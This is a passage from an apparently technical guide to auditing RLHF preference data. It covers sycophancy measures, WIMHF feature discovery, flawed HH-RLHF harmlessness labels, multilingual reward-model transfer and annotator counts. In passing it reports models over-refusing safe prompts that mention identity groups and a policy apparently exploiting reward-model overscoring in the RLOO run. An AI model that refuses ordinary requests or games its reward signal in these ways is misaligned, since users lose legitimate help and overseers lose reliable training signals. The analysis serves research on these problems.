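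Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a finer scale, with seven levels from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. An AI grader placed each answer on the scale. It had earlier matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples. The two answers still landed on the same level in 40% of HH-RLHF pairs, 52% of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) pairs and 70% of Community Alignment pairs. Labels on these tied pairs cannot teach a model whether to agree with the user, at least as this scale measures agreement.

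Each cell's score is the share of pairs in which annotators chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. A positive score means that annotators tended to favour agreement.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| False, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
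| Unsupported, about the user's view of themselves | too few | too few | −7.7% |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena look similar overall, but when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement far more strongly than HH-RLHF's annotators did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave no result for unsupported claims that users made about themselves, because two of the three datasets had 100 or fewer examples. That gap matters for a chatbot whose users ask for reassurance about themselves.

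Their cut-off of 100 pairs is low for measuring small differences. In a cell with 100 pairs, 70% of them ties, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about ±11 points. The margin would be wider if groups of three pairs came from the same decision. A result of −2.3% would then be compatible with a clear preference in either direction, so an auditor should report the number of pairs that are not ties with every percentage.

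### Finding behaviours that nobody listed

All of these counts depend on someone having thought of the behaviour in advance. Movva and colleagues designed What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF) to find the differences between answers automatically. The method first converts each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one from the other:

difference = embedding(A) − embedding(B)

A sparse autoencoder then compresses this difference. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. It has 32 features, of which only about four can be non-zero for a typical pair, so it has to learn differences that recur across many pairs, such as one answer refusing a request while the other complies. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that feature. Sparse autoencoders don't usually allow negative values, but Movva and colleagues allowed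 them because the network otherwise learned two copies of the same difference, one for each direction.

The features begin as unlabelled numbers. To name one, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what separates the answers. GPT-5 mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs without seeing the feature's values. Movva and colleagues test five candidate descriptions this way and use the best. They keep the feature if GPT-5 mini's judgments correlate with its values more than chance would explain. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data.

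The features at this point describe measurable preferences, meaning differences between answers on which annotators could express a view. The method hasn't yet used any labels, so a developer can run it before paying for them. In PRISM, one of the most common features was whether an answer gave several sentences of information rather than refusing or barely replying, which occurred in 23% of pairs. In Community Alignment, the features included whether an answer recommended luxury, technology or outdoor activities. The features probably differ because the researchers generated the answers in different ways.

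The last step finds the expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer annotators chose. It fits a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(A preferred) = σ( α + β · z + γ · length difference )

Here z is the value of the feature, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. The constant α accounts for a general tendency to choose A, and γ accounts for a preference for longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which is how many percentage points more or less often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival.

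### How much WIMHF explains

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same labels. They measured how well each predicted the labels using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so a few simple descriptions captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They captured 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A list of features may therefore miss most of what predicts annotators' choices in HH-RLHF.

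The features also matched many of the reasons people gave for their choices. In 5,000 Community Alignment comparisons where annotators had explained their choice in writing, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. A rival method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose the principles behind annotators' choices. It produced 28 statistically significant features out of 50, compared with 43 for WIMHF, and did not detect LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

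Regression cannot establish why annotators chose an answer. The options in preference data usually differ in many ways at once, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words*. On LMArena, for example, answers that avoided sexual content won 14 points less often, but this might only reflect voters' dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues checked this by removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal, and the effect remained. Few of the other associations were checked this way.

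An average over all topics can also suggest the wrong behaviour. Stressing sustainability carries a 34-point penalty in Community Alignment, but when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. One user had asked for help building a website, and the losing answer recommended a host that ran on renewable energy. Without these examples, the penalty might look like indifference to the environment, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could extend the penalty to questions where the environment does matter. Breaking the penalty down by prompt topic would show whether the dataset has any labels on such questions.

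WIMHF is poorly suited to finding very rare behaviours. An autoencoder with 32 features is unlikely to use one for a difference that almost never occurs, much as k-means is unlikely to form a separate cluster for a rare topic. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues list for any dataset occurs in about 1% of pairs, whereas the Swahili medication cell makes up 0.04% of the invented dataset. They also removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, so their version would have discarded the Swahili questions at the start.

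Allowing more features helps somewhat. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found 24 distinct, describable features with a limit of 32, and 72 with a limit of 128. They prefer the smaller set because the larger one didn't predict annotators' choices any better on average. For an auditor looking for gaps, the extra features are probably useful despite the repetition. The auditor could also run the method separately on each important topic.

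### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues used a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so they needed a common list of features to compare the datasets. They picked 12 general features and took 10,000 random pairs of answers from each dataset, then had GPT-5 mini judge which answer in a pair showed more of each feature. Preferences often reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred answers that did not.

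LMArena and HH-RLHF differ more seriously over refusals. In HH-RLHF, the penalty for fulfilling violent or illegal requests was 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, the penalty for fulfilling harmful requests was 34. In LMArena, the strongest preference was voters' dislike of refusals. Pairs with high values of the refusal feature mostly set a justified refusal against an unsafe answer, so voters weren't just objecting to excessive caution. Movva and colleagues later reversed up to 1,000 of the labels on such pairs, which produced a much safer reward model.

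The RLHFlow training mixture combines two of these conflicting sources. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists 93,301 comparisons from Reddit and 115,396 from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, along with six other sources. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no variable for the source of a label. If the prompt doesn't indicate the source either, the model will average the two groups' preferences about jokes, and the result will depend partly on how many comparisons the developer took from each. A near tie in the combined data may therefore come from two groups with clear and opposite preferences, which is a reason to count each source separately before merging them.

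### Reading HH-RLHF by hand

Automatic methods compare answers with each other, but they don't necessarily show whether the winning answer was any good. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read part of HH-RLHF to check this. The dataset has a helpful portion, in which crowdworkers asked a model for assistance, and a harmless portion, in which they tried to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm, and their prompts ranged from questions about violent crime to asking what the model would write in alphabet soup.

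The researchers took a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 conversations in the harmless portion and classified the answers that annotators had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse. Only one of the researchers read each conversation, so the boundaries between the categories are uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for small errors to explain.

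Counting labels would not have revealed this problem. The harmless portion has tens of thousands of labels, but well-explained refusals won in only about one comparison in eight. WIMHF found that answers expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question won 14 points less often in HH-RLHF, but that average covers both portions, and the helpful one makes up about 73% of the data. The reading showed that annotators in the harmless portion often chose a confused answer because the other was toxic, so the preference against uncertain or deflecting answers may well be weaker or reversed there.

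Chehbouni and colleagues also counted how often prompts contained any of 50 terms for identity groups. Words such as "old", "young" and "American" appeared disproportionately in the helpful portion, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups with requests it should refuse, even though no annotator expressed a view about those groups.

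To test this, the researchers trained three language models with DPO, once on the full dataset and once without the prompts that contained any of the 50 terms. They chose old models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, because these had not had extensive safety training, which could confuse the results. They measured how often each model refused the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution.

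| Model | Safe prompts refused: full data | Safe prompts refused: terms removed | Unsafe prompts refused: full data | Unsafe prompts refused: terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |

After the filtering, GPT-2 and OPT refused fewer safe prompts, as the researchers had expected, but Pythia refused slightly more. All three also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement in GPT-2 and OPT may come from a general decline in refusals. The researchers didn't train models on data with the same number of prompts removed at random, so it is hard to say how much the identity terms themselves contributed.

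A more specific test gives better evidence of the association. The researchers inserted each of the 50 terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older". Filtering reduced refusals for almost all the terms.

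The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur when a model says it doesn't understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training only on the helpful portion. Some of the apparent refusals were therefore probably confused answers of the kind that annotators had often chosen.

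### Comparing the map with what a reward model learned

A map of the data describes what a reward model could learn from them, and SEAL offers a way to check what one did learn. Revel and colleagues divided 19 features of HH-RLHF's answers into two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted to teach, and 17 spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which a model might learn to reward by accident. They then estimated each feature's effect on the scores of a reward model:

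score = prompt effect + Σ β · (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The prompt effect accounts for anything that both answers in a pair share. The coefficient β, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, is the number of points a feature adds to an answer's score when the other features stay the same.

One version of a small open reward model was trained only on other datasets, and a second was trained on HH-RLHF as well. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first to 2.09 in the second, so the model went from penalising harmless answers to rewarding them. The imprint of eloquence, a spoiler feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. HH-RLHF therefore taught the intended preference, but the model still rewarded eloquence, as it had learned to do from the other datasets.

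After training on HH-RLHF, SEAL's reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's pairs. Djuhera and colleagues applied an independent reward model to TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and it disagreed with 20% to 30% of the recorded choices. Such disagreements may come from wrong labels, errors in the reward model or answers that hardly differ. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs where SEAL's reward model contradicted it both before and after training. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the two AI models could also share a bias. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their feature labels sometimes changed when they switched to a different AI labeller.

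They also tested whether changes in style could reverse the reward model's ranking. They had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, then analysed those whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had stayed the same. The reward model's ranking matched the annotators' on 74% of these pairs before the rewrite and 71% after. Of the features they examined, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When a chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to ranking it below the rejected one rose by 13%.

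## Languages with few or no preference labels

HH-RLHF's comparisons are all in English, so a map of its topics and behaviours can't show how a model trained on it will answer in Swahili or Thai. The model will still answer in those languages, and its behaviour may come from the English labels, from what it learned before preference training, or from a few labels by native speakers, if the developer has any.

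### Counts by language

The InstructGPT data included very little Swahili. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of the roughly 110,000 instructions as English. OpenAI's researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher, because the classifier made mistakes. In that case, at least 20 other languages shared about 1,100 instructions or fewer.

More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. English and Spanish dominate, and the researchers attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish machine learning. When Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) later trained reward models on the rankings for *Reuse Your Rewards*, they kept only the three languages with the most data. Russian, the third, had 2,627 training pairs.

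Newer collections are larger, but most languages still have few labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors vote between two models' answers. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes. The table gives training pairs for OpenAssistant, comparisons for HelpSteer3-Preference (calculated from percentages) and prompts for compar:IA.

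| Language | OpenAssistant | HelpSteer3-Preference | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22,076 | 32,413 | 34,335 |
| French | not used | 814 | 357,842 |
| Spanish | 13,714 | 814 | 2,571 |
| Chinese | not used | 2,435 | 563 |
| Russian | 2,627 | 484 | under 234 |
| Portuguese | not used | 452 | 234 |
| Indonesian | not used | 169 | under 234 |
| Arabic | not used | 0 | 384 |
| Swahili | not used | 0 | under 234 |

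The language shares in HelpSteer3-Preference follow those in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share by April 2023. The dataset has about 3,400 comparisons for Python, more than for any natural language except English. On the compar:IA site, people wrote more prompts in Latin (259) than in Portuguese. The site has about 2.4 prompts for every vote, so its 384 Arabic prompts probably produced around 160 votes.

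Community Alignment has far more non-English human labels than HelpSteer3-Preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that 66% of its 233,319 comparisons are not in English, compared with 1% of PRISM's 27,172. Community Alignment's other languages are Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. *PLURAL* (2026) counts 53,988 rows from Indian annotators and 32,648 from Brazilian annotators on prompts they wrote themselves. Some of the Indian annotators may have worked in English, so their rows can't be taken as a count of Hindi labels.

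LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with votes. Slightly more than half of its recent votes were on English conversations. The rest were spread over more than 100 languages, an average of several hundred votes per language, but most of these were on conversations in the common languages.

### Original and translated labels

A dataset's Korean labels may not record Korean speakers' judgments. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Korean speakers judged none of the answers behind the resulting 86,000 Korean labels.

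Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, translated about 50,000 prompts into 22 languages. They paired an answer that one model wrote directly in the target language with a translation of another model's English answer. A reward model labelled the pairs, ranking the translated answer lower 91% of the time. The researchers wanted this result because they hoped to train away the unnatural phrasing that translation leaves. Most of these labels therefore train a model to avoid text that reads like a translation, and none of them are direct evidence of what Turkish or Vietnamese speakers want.

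Original datasets for single languages tend to be small. *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models, describes one, IndoPref, with 522 Indonesian prompts and 4,099 human-labelled pairs.

In the earlier two-weight example, the reward model's scores for two Swahili answers differed by s + t, where s applied to every language and t only to Swahili. A translated label repeats the English annotator's choice, so it can teach the model s but not t. A translated test doesn't measure t either, because a model that has learned s perfectly and ignores t will get full marks.

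### Using a reward model in another language

Wu and colleagues tested transfer by training a reward model on one language's labels and using it to improve a model that writes in another. For summaries, they used human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with 7,679 to 14,031 training examples per language. For dialogue, they used OpenAssistant's English, Spanish and Russian rankings. They used the reward model either to pick the best of several answers (best-of-n) or to guide reinforcement learning.

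Human judges compared models aligned with a foreign-language reward model against the same models before alignment. The aligned models won up to about 70% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. Translating the labels instead worked slightly less well. Across 30 language pairs, with a larger language model as judge, models aligned with a foreign-language reward model won 58.8% of the time, and those aligned using translated labels won 57.5%.

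In some cases, a reward model trained on ratings in another language did better than one trained on ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns accidental associations with particular words, which a model writing in the same language can exploit. They found that word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and text shared a language and 63% when they did not, a small difference that gives the explanation only weak support.

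It is also unclear how much of a preference must transfer for this to work. The dialogue reward models sometimes predicted people's choices less accurately than a rule based only on length. They agreed with that rule 72.6% of the time, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracies. Some of the benefit may therefore come from favouring answers of a certain length, which requires little knowledge of the language. Wu and colleagues expected weaker transfer on questions that depend on culture, and tested only languages with fairly plentiful data.

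Hong and colleagues compared reward models trained on the English originals with ones trained on the machine translations. They used two base models, Llama and Qwen, each with three billion parameters, and tested them on translated versions of RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The models trained on English had higher average scores in all four languages, by 4.3 to 6.0 points with Llama and by 2.6 to 4.3 points with Qwen.

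In Chinese, the averages hide large, opposite effects on reasoning and ordinary chat. With Llama, English training raised accuracy on reasoning by 26.7 points but lowered it on chat by 14.0. Qwen showed the same pattern, with a gain of 16.9 and a loss of 11.1. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that Chinese labels were unnecessary, even though they helped substantially with chat.

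To explain the overall advantage of English labels, Hong and colleagues fed each reward model the same passages in five languages. They measured how far its internal representations of the five versions had merged, compared with the original model. Training on English labels changed this measure least, and training on Korean labels changed it most. In this explanation, English labels work for other languages partly because they preserve what the base model had already learned about those languages.

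This experiment can't show whether Korean speakers would have chosen differently, because both training sets and the test are based on the same English-language judgments. It compares those labels in their original wording with the same labels in translation. The experiment by Wu and colleagues is better evidence on that point because people had rated text in each language, but cultures probably differ little on whether a summary captures an article's main points.

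### Adding languages to preference training

Dang and colleagues came closest to separating the three possible causes. They started with Aya 23, an eight-billion-parameter model that had been trained to follow instructions in 23 languages but not on preference data. They varied the languages in the preference data while keeping the total at 50,000 prompts, except in one larger run.

They trained with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with the original Aya's and could declare a tie. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points.

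| Preference data | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, languages not in the data | RLOO, languages not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | +2.7 | +7.5 | +2.0 | +7.3 |
| Five languages | +4.7 | +18.6 | +3.8 | +19.4 |
| 23 languages | +9.9 | +16.0 | none left out | none left out |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | +11.2 | +16.4 | none left out | none left out |

After DPO on English data, a model's behaviour in other languages depended mostly on its earlier training. The 2-point gain is within sampling error of zero, since 200 test prompts in each of 22 languages give a margin of nearly 3 points even if every result is independent. RLOO transferred more, which fits the argument by Song and colleagues that training on freshly sampled answers gives some protection where the dataset has no coverage. Training on five languages gave much better results than training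 on one for the languages left out, although the two rows average over slightly different sets of languages.

Labels in the language itself helped DPO most. With all 23 languages, each had only about 2,200 prompts, but the average gain was twice as large as with five. This reduced English's own DPO gain from 18.5 points to 8.0. On open-ended questions, RLOO gained nothing overall from going beyond five languages, though it did gain on summaries.

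These results concern general quality. The test prompts came from a set whose compilers had avoided cultural and geographic references, which removed many of the questions where a Turkish speaker's preference might differ from an American's. A reward model chose the training labels and another AI judged the results, so neither training nor evaluation would detect such a difference.

### Annotators' habits transfer too

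Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3-Preference to test whether training on multilingual preferences carries over to English. They trained one reward model on the dataset's English comparisons and another on its multilingual ones, then tested both on RM-Bench, an English benchmark. The multilingual model, trained on about a quarter as much data, scored 82.4%, while the English one scored 79.9%.

The difference came mainly from answer length. When both answers were concise, each model chose the better one about 85% of the time. When the researchers made the worse answer longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. If English labels decide how a model behaves in Swahili, their bias towards long answers will probably affect its Swahili answers too.

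The difference may come from the annotators' training or the prompts rather than from language. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the English data, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual data, who gave milder judgments. The multilingual prompts were also older and perhaps easier. A reward model trained on these labels cannot distinguish annotator habits that come from a language from those that come from a vendor's training.

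The multilingual reward model's better score on RM-Bench didn't lead to a better chatbot either. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests with answers scored by an AI judge. Training with the English reward model raised Llama's score from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it to 69.8.

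### Benchmarks and their blind spots

Gureja and colleagues extended RewardBench to 23 languages in M-RewardBench, published in 2025. They found that reward models were less accurate outside English, and that accuracy fell most in languages with less training data. Hong and colleagues tested ArmoRM, a leading reward model of 2024, on their own translations. It scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

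*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models outperform those in the original M-RewardBench study: Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model used as a judge.

Part of any gap may come from the translation, and published descriptions of M-RewardBench differ on how it was translated. *mR3* describes Google Translate followed by human filtering, whereas *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes professional human translation throughout. A translation error that makes a good answer worse would look like a mistake by the reward model, so an auditor should have native speakers check a sample.

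The benchmark also leaves out the languages of greatest concern. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that none of the benchmark's 23 languages is low-resource, meaning a language with little text or labelled data. Its researchers added Bengali and Kazakh to a similar benchmark with images, again by machine translation. The multilingual benchmark MM-Eval has a subset covering 122 languages, but *mR3* reports results only for its main 18.

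*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced CARB, a test of cultural knowledge built around ten cultures. CARB comes closer to measuring t, the part of a preference that English labels can't supply, but its ten cultures leave out most languages.

### Safety gaps between languages

Refusals are worth measuring separately, because a model can write fluently in a language and still misjudge which requests are dangerous. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the English-trained reward models scored 88% to 89% on RewardBench's safety questions in Spanish and Italian, but 83% to 85% in Korean and Chinese. Training on translated labels lowered safety accuracy in every case, by 0.2 to 4.5 points.

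The gaps are smaller than in reasoning, but all four languages have plenty of data. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models are harder to train for low-resource languages. Dang and colleagues note that safety training has been less reliable in such languages and suspect that reward models are also less reliable there. In their largest RLOO run, performance fell sharply after half a pass through the data. They suggest that the model may have found answers in some languages that the reward model scored too highly.

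Recent human labels do little to fill this gap. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, so its 8,063 multilingual comparisons contain almost no evidence about when a model should refuse. The dataset has no Swahili comparisons. I would therefore treat a model's refusals in a low-resource language as untested until someone measures them in that language, even if the model scores well on M-RewardBench.

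Even a reward model that ranks answers accurately may be unsafe to use with a fixed cut-off. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* gave parallel answers in many languages to four AI judges and four reward models to see whether the scores shifted between languages. Suppose an evaluator adds one point to every Swahili answer, a bias in the direction the paper's title describes. The extra point cancels when the evaluator compares two Swahili answers, so its accuracy on those pairs doesn't change. But a filter that blocks any answer scoring below zero would let through some Swahili answers whose English equivalents it blocks.

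### Two readings of transfer

The experiments support the optimistic view that a shortage of labels in a language matters less than one would expect from the counts. If speakers of different languages mostly want the same things, t is close to zero and English labels can supply nearly all the preference information needed. A reward model trained on English should then match native speakers' preferences about as often as it matches English speakers'. Adding native labels should improve how well the model handles the language but rarely change which response it scores higher.

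On the other reading, English-speaking annotators decide for everyone. If so, the model should transfer well on clarity and correctness but make systematic errors wherever local preferences differ, for example on family obligations or when to send a parent to a health worker. The errors should lean towards what most English-speaking annotators prefer, and labels from native speakers should reverse some of them. More English labels wouldn't help, because they would only make the model more confident in those errors.

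In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared models before and after alignment, including preference training. Performance improved in several languages, which suggests that the benefits of alignment can transfer between languages. But US English gained more than Indian or Nigerian English, and alignment also created disparities in how well models represented opinions from different countries. The dialect comparison involves no translation, and a count by language would put speakers of all three dialects under "English".

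Both readings can be true of the same model on different questions. The evidence for transfer is good for general quality in widely used languages. It is limited for contested questions, because most of these experiments either used English speakers' judgments in translation or avoided culturally specific prompts.

### How to test one language

Auditing a model in a single language requires labels from native speakers that the developer has kept out of training. At least two people should judge each pair, because their agreement with each other limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Wu and colleagues report agreement of 63% on English summaries and 67% on Spanish ones. A reward model that matches Swahili speakers' choices 62% of the time may be doing well if the speakers agree with each other 65% of the time, but badly if they agree 85% of the time.

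The auditor should then collect English labels on similar prompts with the same instructions and compare accuracy in the two languages. With 300 pairs in each language and accuracies around 65%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points. A test this size would detect the drop from English to Spanish that Hong and colleagues found for ArmoRM, but could miss a gap of 5 points.

To find out why accuracy is lower, the native speakers should judge two sets of pairs: one built from English prompts, using translations they have corrected, and one built from prompts people wrote in the language, with answers generated in it. Termignon and colleagues suggest building tests from real users' prompts for this reason, and *PLURAL* used only the prompts annotators had written when it drew on Community Alignment.

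| Accuracy on translated prompts | Accuracy on local prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to English | Close to English | English preferences transfer well |
| Close to English | Lower | Local topics or preferences differ |
| Lower | Lower | The model understands the language poorly, or preferences differ throughout |

Translating the local pairs into English and scoring them again helps distinguish these explanations. If the reward model's rankings now match those of the native speakers, the model had trouble with the language. If they still differ and the translation is sound, the model has probably learned a different preference. The auditor should report results for harmful requests separately from results for harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would do well on the first group and fail the second.

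If the developer has some native labels, the auditor can also train one version of the model with them and one without, then compare both with the starting model. A change in the version trained only on English labels is transfer. A further change in the version that adds the native labels comes from the few people who provided them.

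## Counting the annotators and testing whether others would choose differently

Forty labels from forty Swahili speakers are better evidence of what Swahili speakers want than forty labels from three, but a label count doesn't show the difference. An auditor can count annotators as well as labels, then ask new people to judge the same answers to see whether they choose differently.

### The effective number of annotators

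A simple headcount can also mislead, because most of the people on the list may have done very little. The effective number of annotators allows for this:

effective number = 1 / ( s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N² )

Here s₁ is the first annotator's share of the labels, s₂ is the second's, and so on. The sum in brackets is the chance that two labels picked at random came from the same person. If 50 people each give 2% of the labels, that chance is 1 in 50 and the effective number is 50. When the shares are unequal, the effective number is lower than the headcount. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

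In the invented dataset, 20 annotators gave 4% of the labels each, and the other 180 gave about 0.11% each:

20 × 0.04² + 180 × 0.0011² ≈ 0.0322, so the effective number is about 31

In its cell of medication questions in Swahili, three people gave 32, 5 and 3 of the 40 labels:

0.8² + 0.125² + 0.075² ≈ 0.661, so the effective number is about 1.5

An auditor could not infer the 1.5 in this cell from the figure of 31 for the whole dataset. In an extreme case, 100 annotators could each label a different one of 100 equally large cells. The dataset would have an effective number of 100 annotators, but the labels in each cell would all come from one person. An auditor therefore has to repeat the count for each cell that matters.

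The effective number also determines how far a cell's result could depend on who happened to label it. Suppose Swahili speakers would choose the referral to a health worker 60% of the time on average, but their individual rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the annotators are a random sample of Swahili speakers, the share of labels for the referral has a variance of

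variance = τ² / (effective number) + ( p(1 − p) − τ² ) / n

where p is the average rate (0.6), τ is the standard deviation between people (0.2) and n is the number of labels. The first term comes from differences between people, and only a better spread of annotators can reduce it. The rest comes from chance variation in single choices, which more labels from anyone will reduce. The table gives the square root of the variance as the typical error.

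| Labels in the cell | Effective number | Typical error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| 40, divided 32, 5 and 3 | 1.5 | 18 points |
| 4,000, divided in the same proportions | 1.5 | 16 points |
| 40, each from a different person | 40 | 8 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels from the same three people would barely help. Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because it treats annotators as independent. People who trained with the same vendor, or who discuss hard cases in a shared chat room, may tend to favour the same responses.

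### How few people labelled the early datasets

The invented dataset's proportions are realistic for 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers in the United States produced about 80% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. (The paper separately gives 80% as the share collected through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.) The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated ones. They did not select people by how they labelled.

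OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions, relied on even fewer people. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues report in *WebGPT* that 56 contractors worked on the project and that five of them provided around half of the data. The data included about 21,500 comparisons between answers and about 6,000 demonstrations of web searches.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful behaviour. At each turn, the workers chose the more harmful of two answers, so their 38,961 conversations also produced preference labels. About 50 of the workers carried out 80% of these conversations.

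Calculating the effective number of annotators requires every annotator's share of the work, but the busiest group's share is enough to set an upper limit. The limit assumes that the work was divided equally within that group and equally among everyone else. Any inequality within either group would lower the number.

| Dataset | Annotators | Work done by the busiest | Highest possible effective number |
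|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | uncertain | about 20 people gave 80% | 31 |
| WebGPT | 56 | 5 people gave about 50% | 18 |
| Anthropic's red-team data | 324 | about 50 people gave 80% | 77 |
| InstructGPT | about 40 | unknown | 40 |

The number of annotators for HH-RLHF is uncertain because the only available count is second-hand. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists 115 annotators, but 115 people also answered a demographic survey in the red-team study, so the figure may be a count of those respondents. The upper limit would be 31 either way.

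Volunteer projects can also overrepresent some annotators. Köpf and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAssistant's most engaged contributors gave far more annotations than others, so their values carry more weight. In the project's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents were men.

Two later datasets spread the work much more evenly. PRISM's 1,500 annotators made an average of 18 comparisons each, with a median of 19. Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators averaged 65, with a median of 67. If a few people had done most of the work, the average would be far above the median, as in the invented dataset, where the average is 500 and the median is 111.

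### What agreement rates can show

A small group of annotators matters less if other people would have made the same choices. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 pairs of answers and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two people agree this often if each has about a 75% chance of picking the more popular answer, since 0.75² + 0.25² is about 0.63. The researchers suspected that these pairs were unusually difficult, because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

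The 63% could mean that the researchers and crowdworkers wanted different things, or that everyone chose somewhat inconsistently. Agreement among the annotators helps to tell which. In the WebGPT project, researchers agreed with annotators 74% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. The two groups therefore seem to have had similar preferences, although the annotators were following the researchers' detailed instructions.

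Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate set of contractors, who gave no training labels and took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening for like-minded people can't fully explain the agreement.

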